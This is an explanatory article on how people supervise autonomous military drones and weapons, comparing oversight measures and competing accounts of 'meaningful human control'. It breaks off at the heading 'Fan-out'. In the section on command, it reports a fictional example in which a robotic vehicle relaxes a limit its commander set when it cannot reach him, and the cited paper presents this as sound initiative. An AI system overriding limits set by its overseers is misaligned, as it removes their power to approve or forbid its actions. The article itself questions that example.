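# Human supervision of autonomous military systems: how many machines, how often, and which decisions

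## Three ways to measure human involvement

Armed forces operate aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that do part of their work without a person steering them. People still supervise these machines by choosing where they go and what they look for, monitoring their progress and, in many cases, deciding whether they may fire. The amount of supervision varies widely between systems, and the usual word for the variation, "autonomy", covers several things at once. For example, a drone may fly itself for a whole day but be unable to release a weapon without a human order, while a missile battery with a crew at its screens around the clock may fire before any of them has worked out what the radar has detected.

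Governments, lawyers and campaigners disagree about how much human involvement the use of force requires, and many of them call the standard they want "meaningful human control". Applying such a standard requires a way to describe what the people in a given system do. Three measures cover most of this: how many machines one person supervises, how often the person deals with them, and which decisions the person makes. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers work with robots, similarly lists the growing number of robots per person, the greater autonomy of each robot and the delegation of complex actions as separate changes.

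### Supervisory control

Engineers call the general arrangement supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, summarized a workshop at which nine specialists tried to define it. One or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it occasionally and receive information from it. The computer "closes the control loop", which means that it repeatedly reads its sensors, works out a correction and moves the controls without waiting for anyone. A driver who sees a bend and turns the wheel is doing the computer's part of that job, while a person who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and leaves the room is doing the supervisor's.

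Sheridan and Hennessy compared the computer to a knowledgeable member of staff who stands between the person and the process. They warned that such systems still depend on human decisions even though people do less of the steering, so a bad decision by the supervisor still does damage. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, describes the same shift in the armed forces, where highly automated aircraft and missiles have moved operators from manual control towards planning.

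### The steps of an attack and the "loop"

To carry out an attack, people or machines have to find a possible target, identify it, decide whether to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Other writers divide the sequence differently. In the 1970s John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described air combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, 2008) uses two of Boyd's stages in a glossary of robot terms. Cummings and colleagues draw on research on automation and divide the sequence into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In this version, designers can automate each stage to a different degree. For example, software might find and identify a vehicle, a person might decide to attack it, and the missile might then guide itself.

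The best-known labels for human involvement concern only part of this sequence. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three groups:

- **In the loop:** the weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- **On the loop:** the weapon does both under the oversight of a person who can override it.
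- **Out of the loop:** the weapon does both with no human input or interaction.

The labels leave out who planned the patrol, how many weapons the person is watching and how long the person has to react. Human Rights Watch (2013) explained that, in both that briefing paper and its 2012 report, "fully autonomous weapons" included out-of-the-loop weapons and also on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. (The US military's directive instead counts human-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon system.) Because supervision can be too limited to count, assessing human involvement also requires knowing how much time and attention the person has.

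### Consent and exception

A scale from a US drone programme gives more exact terms for the moment of decision. The X-45 was an experimental combat drone that Boeing, the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, developed in the early 2000s. The National Research Council's *Autonomous Vehicles in Support of Naval Operations* (2005) reproduces the four levels that the programme used:

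| Level | What the machine does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual operation | Flies itself | Directs all mission functions |
| 2. Management by consent | Recommends actions for selected functions and prompts the operator at key points | Supplies the information or decision |
| 3. Management by exception | Acts by itself when there is too little time for the operator to respond, and reports progress | May override, change, cancel or redirect the action within a time limit |
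| 4. Fully autonomous | Acts by itself in the same circumstances, and reports progress | Receives the reports |

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. If the person is distracted or unsure and doesn't respond, the machine therefore attacks only under management by exception. The American Patriot air-defence system can run either way. According to Cummings and colleagues, its operator must approve each launch in semi-automatic mode, and has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in automatic mode.

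On the X-45 scale, the aircraft flies itself even at the "manual" level, so the operator never steers it with a joystick. The descriptions of levels 3 and 4 differ only in the operator's power to step in and the exceptions that come up for decision. If the time limit is too short for the operator to use that power, the two levels are nearly the same.

Consent and exception can also apply to each function separately. The same drone might reroute around a storm unless its operator objects (exception) but release a bomb only if the operator approves (consent). "In the loop" and "on the loop" refer only to the decision to strike, with the first corresponding to consent and the second to exception.

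### Counting machines, contact and decisions

**The oversight ratio** is the number of machines that one person supervises. It falls below one when several people run a single machine, as has been normal for large military drones. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations, contrasts DARPA's baseline of at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft with a DARPA programme in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft.

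The ratio depends on who is counted. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Pentagon's scientific advisers, found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one drone combat air patrol. Counting all of them gives well under a hundredth of a patrol per person. But most of them had no say over where an aircraft flew or what it attacked, so a ratio meant to describe control should exclude them.

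**Interaction frequency** is how often a person gives a machine input or checks its work, from continuously to once in tens of hours. The most developed attempt to measure it comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003 NIST brought together robot specialists from more than 20 government organisations, and their working group produced a framework called ALFUS, short for Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems. Huang, Messina and Albus (2007), in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework*, set out its measures. One of them is a simple fraction:

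contact share = human intervention time ÷ mission time

An operator who spends 45 minutes dealing with a drone during a five-hour flight has a contact share of 15 per cent. The fraction is useful, but it needs a rule about what counts as contact. A person who watches a drone's video for all five hours and never touches the controls has a contact share of 100 per cent if watching counts and zero if it does not. Huang and colleagues suggested splitting interaction time into parts such as actuation, monitoring and the collection of sensor data, but left that for later work.

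A description of interaction frequency should also give the longest interval without contact, not only the share of time in contact. Forty-five minutes of contact might mean a single briefing at the start followed by more than four hours without contact, or a minute of attention every six or seven minutes. The share is the same, but a person in the second case is far more likely to notice that a school bus has stopped beside the target.

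People can have considerable influence over a system they rarely contact. ALFUS has a separate measure for how much of the mission plan people prepared in advance. A cruise missile that follows a human-made plan exactly needs no contact after launch, but it makes few choices of its own.

**The decisions the person makes** are harder to put on a scale. ALFUS grades what it calls the level of human interaction, meaning the level of authority at which the operator deals with the machine. It has seven steps. The orders in the right-hand column are invented, for a patrol drone:

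| Level of interaction | An order at that level |
|---|---|
| Assign mission | "Stop rocket attacks from this valley tonight." |
| Assign strategic goals | "Deny the enemy use of the northern road." |
| Assign tactical goals | "Find any launcher on this stretch before it can fire." |
| Assign mission tasks | "Search the quarry, then the farm, then the bridge." |
| Route | "Fly through these six points." |
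| Autopilot | "Hold this height and heading." |
| Servo | "Move the left aileron by three degrees." |

The important division is between assigning mission tasks and assigning tactical goals. A person who assigns mission tasks decides which steps the machine takes and in what order, while a person who assigns a goal leaves those decisions to the machine. Higher on the scale, the person decides larger matters and the machine settles more of the details, including some that may determine who gets hurt.

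This scale does not include target approval. ALFUS includes an "operator approval query", but under a separate measure of how the machine communicates with people. A description of the human decisions in a weapon system therefore has to record both the level at which a person gives orders and which of the machine's choices need a person's consent.

### The case against a single number

Many organisations have tried to combine these measures into a single "level of autonomy". The US Army had a ten-level scale for its planned robotic vehicles, the Air Force had another, and the X-45 programme had four levels. The National Research Council compared such scales in 2005 and found that the middle levels of one often had no counterpart in another. Its committee concluded that the problem was the attempt to reduce autonomy to a single scale.

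The committee began by defining a mission as a hierarchy of activities, sequenced to reach a goal. The top level consists of phases such as launch, the flight out, operations in the target area, the flight back and recovery, each of which breaks down into smaller and smaller activities. Designers can choose a different mix of person and machine for every activity. A drone might take off under human control, cross the sea alone, search with software while an analyst interprets the pictures, and wait for a person to authorize firing. A single score for that flight would be either an average that describes none of its parts or the score of one part chosen to represent the rest.

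The committee proposed two scales instead of one. The first measures how complex a mission the system can perform, and the second measures how much of the mission the machine does without people. A thermostat does a trivial task with full autonomy, while a crewed fighter carries out a very complex mission with little automation beyond its autopilot. But when the committee plotted the drones of the day on both scales, most fell close to a straight line, with the more autonomous drones doing the more complex jobs.

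As the committee pointed out, nothing forces the two quantities to move together, and a single scale will misdescribe any system that lies off that line. This is true however the line is explained. It could support a single scale, since one number can represent both quantities if they rise together in practice. The committee instead took it as a sign that designers had followed the diagonal without considering the alternatives. The positions were rough estimates for a handful of systems, so they cannot show which reading is right.

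The committee's own scheme also has weaknesses. The committee described the autonomy axis both as the percentage of time without operator intervention and as the percentage of mission capabilities that the machine handles. These percentages differ whenever a person makes one quick but decisive choice. The committee then multiplied complexity by autonomy to get a "mission autonomy" score from 1 to 10. This brings back the problem it had just identified, because an easy task done entirely by machine can get the same score as a hard mission done mostly by people.

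The NIST group also doubted the value of single scores. Huang and colleagues rated systems on mission complexity, environmental complexity and independence from people, partly because a washing machine runs its cycle without human help but isn't considered highly autonomous. They noted that ratings of 5, 5 and 5, of 2, 5 and 8, and of 7, 2 and 6 all add up to 15, and questioned whether that total would be useful. They kept a combined index in their diagram but greyed it out because most of the group thought it too simple.

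The Defense Science Board went further in 2012 and urged the Pentagon to give up "levels of autonomy" altogether. It argued that a system can be at several levels at once, because some functions need a person while others run alone, and that the division of labour changes from one phase of a mission to the next. This is a good argument against grading whole vehicles, but a weaker one against grading each function separately, because "weapon release by consent" clearly describes how a drone's weapons are controlled, whatever the rest of the aircraft is doing.

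### One mission, run three ways

A hypothetical mission shows how the measures work together. Armed drones patrol a road for ten hours. An enemy moves rocket launchers along the road, and the drones must find the launchers, destroy them and check the results.

In the *steered run*, a pilot and a sensor operator fly one aircraft together. They choose its path minute by minute, point its camera, identify the launcher and fire.

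In the *mission run*, one commander has four aircraft. She spends 15 minutes entering an order that states the purpose of the patrol, the area, the kind of target and the limits on force. She then looks at the team's reports for five minutes every hour, nine times in all. The aircraft divide the road among themselves, decide where to search first and attack whatever fits the order. She learns of a strike at her next check.

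In the *approval run*, one officer sits at a console while twelve aircraft fly a patrol. Software planned the entire patrol from a standing order that someone else wrote. When an aircraft finds what its software classes as a launcher, the officer receives a picture and a request to attack, and the aircraft does not attack unless he approves. He receives six requests during the ten-hour patrol and spends 30 seconds on each.

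| | Steered run | Mission run | Approval run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight ratio | 0.5 | 4 | 12 |
| Contact share | 100% | 10% (60 of 600 minutes) | 0.5% (3 of 600 minutes) |
| Longest time without contact | Seconds | 55 minutes | Possibly hours |
| Level of orders | Servo to route | Whole mission | None |
| Who puts the steps in order | The crew | The aircraft | Planning software |
| Who decides on each strike | The crew | The aircraft | The officer |
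| Loop term for the strike | In the loop | Out of the loop | In the loop |

The officer in the approval run approved every strike but had no say in where the aircraft searched, what they passed over or when they stopped searching. The loop terms put him in the same category as the crew of the steered run, who did everything. The commander in the mission run counts as out of the loop, although she set the purpose of the operation and gave it twenty times as much attention as the officer did.

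A single scale does not describe the approval run well. To simplify their framework, Huang and colleagues drew up a summary table that matches each range of contact time with a kind of decision. It matches people who approve decisions and set tactical goals with a contact share of 36 to 65 per cent, those who set strategic goals with 6 to 35 per cent, and a machine "performing on its own" with a share near zero. The mission run fits the table well enough, but the approval run does not, because its decisions place it in the middle and its contact time places it at the very top.

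Small changes to the example alter one measure and leave the others almost unchanged. If the commander's aircraft had to hold fire until her next hourly check, her ratio and timetable would stay the same, but she would decide on every strike, and a launcher might have up to 55 minutes to drive away. If she had eight aircraft under the same order and timetable, the ratio would double and her decisions would not change, though each aircraft would get under 40 seconds of her attention per check instead of 75. If the officer had a single aircraft and watched its video for all ten hours, his ratio would drop from 12 to 1 and his contact share would rise to 100 per cent (if watching counts), but he would still do no planning.

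The three measures are defined separately, but in practice they affect one another because a person's attention is limited. If each machine needs someone's undivided attention for a tenth of the time, one person can supervise at most ten, and fewer when two need help at once. Estimates of fan-out, the number of machines one person can run effectively, start from this kind of calculation. A force that wants more machines per person must therefore reduce the time each machine needs. It can do this by handing over the planning, as in the approval run, or the decision to strike, as in the mission run.

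## Arguments over what makes human involvement count as control

People still take part in an attack when a force hands the planning or the decision to strike to an autonomous system, but philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about when taking part amounts to control. Ekelhof (2019) and Musco Eklund, in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2020), looked for common ground among the definitions of "meaningful human control". *Meaningful Human Command* summarises their work and lists four elements that most definitions share: operators have training and clear information, they have the means and the time to intervene, the system has proved predictable in testing, and someone is accountable for it from design to retirement.

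That list is easy to accept because it leaves open how much information and time are enough, and whether a person must use them at every strike. People who accept it still disagree about hard cases. Suppose a commander marks a square on a map, ten kilometres on each side, and orders 50 armed drones to destroy any rocket launcher they find there in the next two hours. Her oversight ratio is 50, and after launch she does not watch the drones, contact them or approve anything they do. She chose the area, the time and the kind of target, while the drones decide where to search and what to hit.

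### Information, action and accountability

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons. British ministers had promised that weapons would always operate under human control. But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and thought this would be legal if the software properly assessed the rules of war.

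Article 36 replied that someone always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is not enough. (If it were, the ministers' promise would rule out nothing.) The organisation called instead for control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements:

- **Information:** the operator and the planners know the surroundings of the target, why the system proposed a particular object, what the mission is for, and what the weapon will do there at once and in the longer term.
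- **Action:** a person takes a positive step to start the attack.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for the outcome.

The 50 drones appear to fail this standard. The commander took a positive step by launching them and can answer for the result, but she does not know why the software classed any particular object as a launcher or what was next to it. Article 36 did allow one attack to cover several targets, so if she already knew of eight launchers parked together in an empty field, she could have had the necessary information before launch. On this account, control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely thought about the target, its context and the likely effects.

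Much then depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) considered that an attack starts when someone activates the weapon, since anything in the area that fits its target profile is in danger from then on. Other lawyers hold that an attack starts each time the weapon detects or selects a target. The commander has launched a single two-hour attack on the first view, but on the second she has launched a separate attack on each target without considering any of them individually.

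Counting the whole patrol as one attack doesn't obviously help her. The law requires people to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, and a longer attack leaves more time for this to become apparent.

Approving each strike would not automatically satisfy Article 36 either. Its later briefing on British policy (Article 36, 2015) insisted that control must be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The officer in the approval run, who spent 30 seconds on each request, would seem to fall short of that standard unless the picture in front of him contained enough information for him to disagree with the request.

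Article 36 also made a moral argument in the 2013 paper. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and nobody can say exactly how much harm is excessive. Article 36 argued that the law has force because people choose to comply when they could do otherwise. On this view, handing the judgement to software would change the nature of the law even if the software got the answers right.

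### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, approached the problem through psychology. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, ranked five ways of dividing the choice of target between a person and a program:

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
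| 2 | The program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | The program selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

Level 3 is management by consent, and level 4 is management by exception. Sharkey therefore rejected an arrangement that most people would say has a human in the loop.

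Sharkey argued from the idea that people reason in two ways. Automatic reasoning is fast and suits tasks like riding a bicycle, but it leads people to suppress doubt, invent causes and overlook missing evidence. Someone relying on it might mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles, or assume that a man firing a gun is hostile without noticing the wolf hunting his goats. Slower, deliberate reasoning can correct such mistakes, though stress and hurry easily disrupt it. Sharkey argued that when a program offers one target for approval, people tend to trust it and stop looking for contrary evidence. He cited Mary Cummings's experiment on missile planning, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

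The case against level 4 depends only partly on how operators behave. Under a veto system the attack goes ahead by default, which Sharkey thought undermined legal presumptions that protect civilians. This objection would hold even if every operator were alert and sceptical. The case against level 3 rests on how people behave. An officer with ten minutes, good video and a record of refusing doubtful requests may deliberate as carefully as someone choosing from a list. Boulanin and colleagues accordingly treated approval as a form of remote control when the person deliberates adequately about the specific target. When approval is only a rubber stamp, they wrote, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled one.

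The 50 drones are at level 5 on Sharkey's scale, and a veto would move them only to level 4. He required a commander to have full awareness of the target area when starting a specific attack, to notice and react to changes, to take an active mental part, to have time to deliberate, and to be able to call the attack off quickly. These conditions limit the oversight ratio but don't set a specific number. If each target needs five minutes of thought and the drones find 50 targets, the thinking alone takes 250 minutes, but the patrol lasts only 120. The commander could deal with at most 24 targets, and only if they arrived one at a time.

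Applied literally, the scale would also rule out guns that defend ships against missiles, because people often have no time to deliberate. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) kept Sharkey's levels with slight changes but proposed "if-then" rules to decide which one applies. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part states the human involvement the law should require. Such rules could require less human involvement for a gun that fires only at missiles over open sea than for drones searching farmland.

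Full awareness is a demanding standard for ordinary weapons too, since a crew firing artillery over a hill does not see everything around the target. Roff and Moyes (2016) listed as an open question how far current practice should set the standard, given that human control over existing weapons already has limits. If it does set the standard, Sharkey is asking for more than armies now achieve; otherwise, some of his conditions may apply to artillery as well.

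### Responding to reasons and answering for the result

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. Fischer and Ravizza held that a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while an injured person lies in the street fails the first test, because they recognise a strong reason to help but can't act on it. Someone acting under brainwashing fails the second.

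The two Delft philosophers extended the theory from a single mind to a system of people and machines. Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts of its environment. They drew the condition from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it covers situations that never occurred. If children were at the target, the system would detect them and change its behaviour as the responsible people's reasons required. If there were none, it would not report any.

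A good record is therefore not enough. The philosophers described an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but researchers found that it was detecting snow in the background and would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Likewise, drones that have destroyed only real launchers may have been responding to something that happened to appear alongside launchers in the training pictures.

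Their *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be in control at the last moment. A drunk driver may be incapable of steering when the car crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

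The people who understand a weapon can be different from those who accept responsibility for it. The philosophers imagined programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it properly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then has both the understanding and the responsibility that the tracing condition requires. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

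Whether the commander controls the 50 drones depends on whether they would act as she would in circumstances she may never see. For example, if a school bus stopped beside a launcher and she would have held fire, the drones would have to hold fire too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven thought the systems of 2018 could not adjust to such changes in an unstructured environment, so they would have denied that she controlled the patrol. They left open the possibility that future autonomous weapons could meet this test, and machine vision has improved a great deal since.

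Their account implies that a commander can have meaningful control over a war crime, an odd consequence that the philosophers accepted. If she knowingly sends a weapon that cannot obey the laws of war, because she wants the advantage it brings, and it does what she intends, both conditions hold. Control is thus necessary for using a weapon properly but doesn't guarantee it. The account is also hard to apply without deciding whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them. The philosophers left both decisions to the people who regulate and design each system.

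### Limits on target, area and time

For Boulanin and colleagues, the main difficulty with an autonomous weapon is that something in its surroundings sets it off. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. They asked for two things from the user: reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects in that particular setting, and real judgement and intent in the specific attack. People can obtain these through three kinds of control:

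- **Control over the weapon**, such as limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the size of the effects, with a way to shut the weapon down if it malfunctions or leaves its area.
- **Control over the surroundings**, such as keeping civilians out with warnings, barriers or an exclusion zone at sea.
- **Control through interaction**, meaning that people supervise the weapon and can intervene.

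The type of target matters because some objects are military by nature and others only by use. A warship will almost certainly still be a military target in an hour. A house that soldiers are using stops being a military target when they leave, and a bridge may be one on some days and not on others. A person can surrender in seconds. The longer the weapon searches, the more such changes can occur between the commander's decision and the strike.

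ICRC (2022), a statement of the Red Cross's position, turned these ideas into proposed rules. It called for limits on the types of target, on the duration, geographical scope and scale of use, and on the situations of use, such as allowing use only where there are no civilians. It also called for effective supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation. The limit on scale is the closest these proposals come to limiting the number of machines.

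On this account, whether the 50 drones are acceptable could depend on where they are used. If they were sent against missiles over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, they might need little further contact. If they were sent after trucks in a farming district for two hours, someone would need to watch them and be able to stop them, and the search might also have to be shorter and cover a smaller area. The commander's failure to approve individual strikes would not by itself make the drones' use unacceptable, but her failure to watch probably would, because the authors thought supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

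The flexibility comes at a price. The authors concluded that no single combination of measures suits every situation, so two officers could apply the same framework to the same patrol and reach different answers. The accounts also put quite different demands on the people involved:

| Account | Oversight ratio | Contact | Decisions people must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | No number, but each attack needs timely thought | At the start of every attack | Whether to attack, knowing why the system proposed the target |
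| Sharkey | No number, but each target needs deliberation | At every attack, with the power to stop it | The choice of each target |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | No limit | No minimum | None in particular, if both conditions hold |
| Boulanin and colleagues | Depends on the weapon, the place and the users | Supervision in most settings | The kind of target, area and duration, and whether to intervene |

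Boulanin and colleagues did report one formula for the number of people, by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke:

people needed = vehicles + payloads + 1

The formula requires one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Fifty drones with one payload each would need 101 people, an oversight ratio of about 0.5 drones per person. The formula can therefore never permit one person to run several machines. The dispute is over whether machines that coordinate among themselves need a separate person for every vehicle and payload.

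### Control through planning and command

Roff and Moyes noted that "control" might refer to the technology itself or to the wider situation in which someone uses it. Those who look to the wider situation argue that human involvement at the moment of attack is not enough for control, since an officer may approve whatever the screen proposes. They also argue that it is unnecessary, since people can exercise control through the decisions they make beforehand.

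Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides these decisions among three groups. Designers choose the training data, the learning method and what the operator's screen displays. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, where, for how long and against what, and they oversee training and maintenance. Operators guide the weapon, watch it and stop it if necessary. The article argues that operators may have the least control, since they face fatigue, overload and machines that act faster than a person can think. The limits a commander sets on a mission can matter more than an operator's last-minute intervention.

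On this view, the commander of the 50 drones may have exercised a good deal of control. She chose the square, the two hours and the type of target, and other people had tested the drones and written their software. The legal scholar Mark Roorda has similarly argued that autonomous weapons can remain under control if commanders follow NATO's existing procedures for planning attacks. If a commander used the weapon in circumstances it did not suit, responsibility would trace to that decision.

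Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control does not require a person to be close to the attack in space or time. But they doubted that existing procedures were enough, because a procedure can require commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they can. They cited a list by the former war-crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon of what a general would have to weigh, including how well the weapon can comply with the law where it would be used, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether staff could switch it off at once if conditions changed.

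*Meaningful Human Command* goes further and proposes replacing "control" with "command". Armies already practise mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. The paper would extend this relationship to machines. It gives three reasons why close control works badly in war. Continuous observation and the ability to intervene at any moment depend on a link between person and machine, which an enemy can attack with jamming and other electronic warfare. Waiting for a person loses the speed that forces buy such machines for. And armies assign responsibility through the chain of command, in which the paper argues someone has always decided to deploy the system.

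Enemies can jam radio links and have good reason to. This makes reliance on contact a military disadvantage, but it doesn't show that a machine without contact is under control. Boulanin and colleagues argued instead that, because an enemy may cut the link, users need tighter limits on targets and a mechanism that deactivates the weapon when it strays outside its bounds. A drone that holds fire when it loses contact may fail in its mission, but it leaves its commander's authority intact. If it carries on, it may succeed, but it risks doing something the commander would have forbidden.

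The paper's only worked example, which is fictional, involves this choice. A commander orders a robotic vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and to notify him if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to notify the commander, but the message fails to get through, so the vehicle relaxes the limit and takes the detour. The commander approves the detour partway through. The paper presents the vehicle's action as disciplined initiative that serves the commander's intent.

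The decision looks sensible in an ambulance, but the same behaviour in an armed drone could mean a strike outside the marked square that nobody can approve or prevent. The story also provides much of the paper's support for its claim that machines can follow a commander's intent and show bounded initiative, but it cannot test that claim because it was written to illustrate it.

The argument from responsibility is also incomplete, because naming a responsible commander gives investigators someone to question but does not establish that she controlled the strike. An army can hold her answerable for anything her unit does, including what she could not have foreseen. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warned that blame may be unfair and hard to enforce in court when the person lacked the matching knowledge and opportunity.

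### People who were not there when the commander decided

The main objection to treating planning as control is that nobody can know in advance who will enter the area. A plan rests on assumptions about who and what is there, and an attack may become unlawful if those assumptions stop being true. For this reason, Boulanin and colleagues held that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

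This reply is much weaker for long attacks, because a square that is empty at launch may not stay empty. Suppose civilian vehicles enter the commander's square at random, at an average rate of three an hour. The chance that none enters during an attack lasting *t* hours is e<sup>−3t</sup>, which is about 90 per cent for a two-minute attack and about 0.25 per cent for the two-hour patrol.

Defenders of planning can answer that contact does not guarantee that anyone will notice the newcomer, since a tired operator with 50 video feeds could easily miss a car. They can add that the drones might notice it themselves. Boulanin and colleagues found that some experts at a 2019 workshop thought better technology could in time reduce the need for human control during an attack. Others held that the law requires people to make judgements however capable the weapon becomes, because weighing civilian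 harm against military advantage is a matter of values rather than calculation.

Better sensors help more with recognising a civilian car than with deciding what its presence means. A person may also choose to spare a lawful target, though the law does not require it. Boulanin and colleagues pointed out that a weapon acting on a target profile removes the user's discretion not to shoot, unless someone is watching with the time and the means to intervene. A programmer could write a rule for white flags, but an order given two hours earlier cannot cover every occasion on which a person might have shown mercy.

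### Orders to a swarm

Supervising a swarm is a different problem from supervising 50 separate drones with the same task. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) describes a swarm as a group of systems that interact and act collectively towards a common goal, with an operator who steers the group or parts of it rather than each machine. Drones that attack at the same time without coordinating among themselves do not meet this definition. Ukraine's strike on Russian airbases in June 2025, which used about 100 drones and reportedly a pilot for each, was therefore not a swarm.

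If a commander gives one order to a group of 50 machines, her oversight ratio could be counted as 50 or 1. The larger number describes how much force she has released, and the smaller one is closer to the work of giving the order. Neither is the number of targets that someone should have considered.

Verbruggen distinguished centralised swarms, in which a leader or a hierarchy assigns tasks, from decentralised ones. The machines in a decentralised swarm may agree on a plan, for instance by voting or holding an auction, or they may only react to their neighbours, so that coordination emerges without an overall plan.

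Suppose each drone in a swarm searches alone until two neighbours turn towards something, and then follows them. Two drones mistake the same tractor for a launcher and turn towards it. Others follow, then more follow those, and soon much of the swarm is over one farm. The commander did not order this, and nothing in the software specifies it. Someone could understand every rule in a single drone and still fail to predict what 50 of them will do, which makes it harder to find a person who meets the tracing condition. It also undermines the reasonable certainty about effects that the SIPRI and Red Cross account requires. Article 36 would require an explanation of why the swarm chose the tractor, and that explanation would depend on the movements of many machines. Having a person deliberate about each target, as Sharkey proposes, would restore control but remove much of the speed and independence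 that make a swarm useful.

Swarms also complicate the argument about jamming. According to Verbruggen, decentralised swarms resist disruption best because they need less communication with the operator and have no leader to lose, but they are less predictable than centralised ones. Commanders therefore have more difficulty planning for the behaviour of the swarms that can best operate without contact.

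Burak Oktenli's *Whose Decision Was It?* (Lieber Institute, 2026) linked responsibility to the rule a swarm uses to turn its members' readings into an action. In small groups where each drone engages only when its own threshold is met and people confirm each step, investigators can trace the confirmations. In a large group that succeeds if enough members reach their targets, no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation was lawful. Where one drone leads and the rest follow, the decision is easy to locate, but anyone who deceives the leader misdirects the whole group. Engineers and commanders set the rule before the swarm flies, so if the design does not require a human decision, investigators cannot find one later.

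Oktenli therefore wanted lawyers to examine the rule when they review a new weapon. He also supported tamper-proof records of what the sensors detected, the software's confidence level and when it acted. However, these records could be consistent but wrong if an enemy fed a swarm false information over several weeks.

His claim that responsibility "diffuses" in large swarms can be disputed, because one person still ordered the launch, and an army can decide in advance that this person answers for everything that follows. But if the commander could not have predicted the strike on the farm, her responsibility for it comes from her rank and her decision to accept the risk. Whether that is enough is a moral and legal question that more detailed records would not answer.

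### Which disagreements evidence could resolve

Argument alone can rule out some standards. A human decision before each strike does not guarantee control, because an officer may approve a picture he has no means of questioning. Control is also different from lawfulness, because a person can control an unlawful weapon and knowingly misuse it. A limit on the number of machines per person, by itself, would allow one person to run a single drone badly but forbid another to run 50 against missiles over an empty sea.

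Other disagreements are partly about facts. The strength of Sharkey's case against level 3 depends partly on whether operators with enough time and information reliably refuse bad targets. The case for planning depends on how long a commander's assumptions usually hold, whether commanders understand their machines, and whether the machines respond correctly when a bus appears unexpectedly. Philosophers can explain why these things matter, but they can't determine how often operators, plans or machines fail, how many targets the commander could weigh properly in two hours, or how many drones she could watch before missing something important.

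Some objections do not depend on how well the machines perform. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, told diplomats in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people reduces those people to objects. Someone who agrees with him will still object if the 50 drones make fewer mistakes than a human crew, while someone who cares only about the number of civilians killed will want to know how many fewer mistakes they make.

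## Mathematical models of how many machines one person can supervise

Engineers often want to know how many machines one person can supervise before they build a system or recruit anyone to test it. Their models treat the operator's attention as limited time and calculate how much of it each machine uses. The models can show that a proposed number of machines is too high, but they are much weaker evidence that a number is safe, because researchers developed most of them for robots that search mazes and buildings, where a hurried decision rarely hurts anyone.

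### Fan-out

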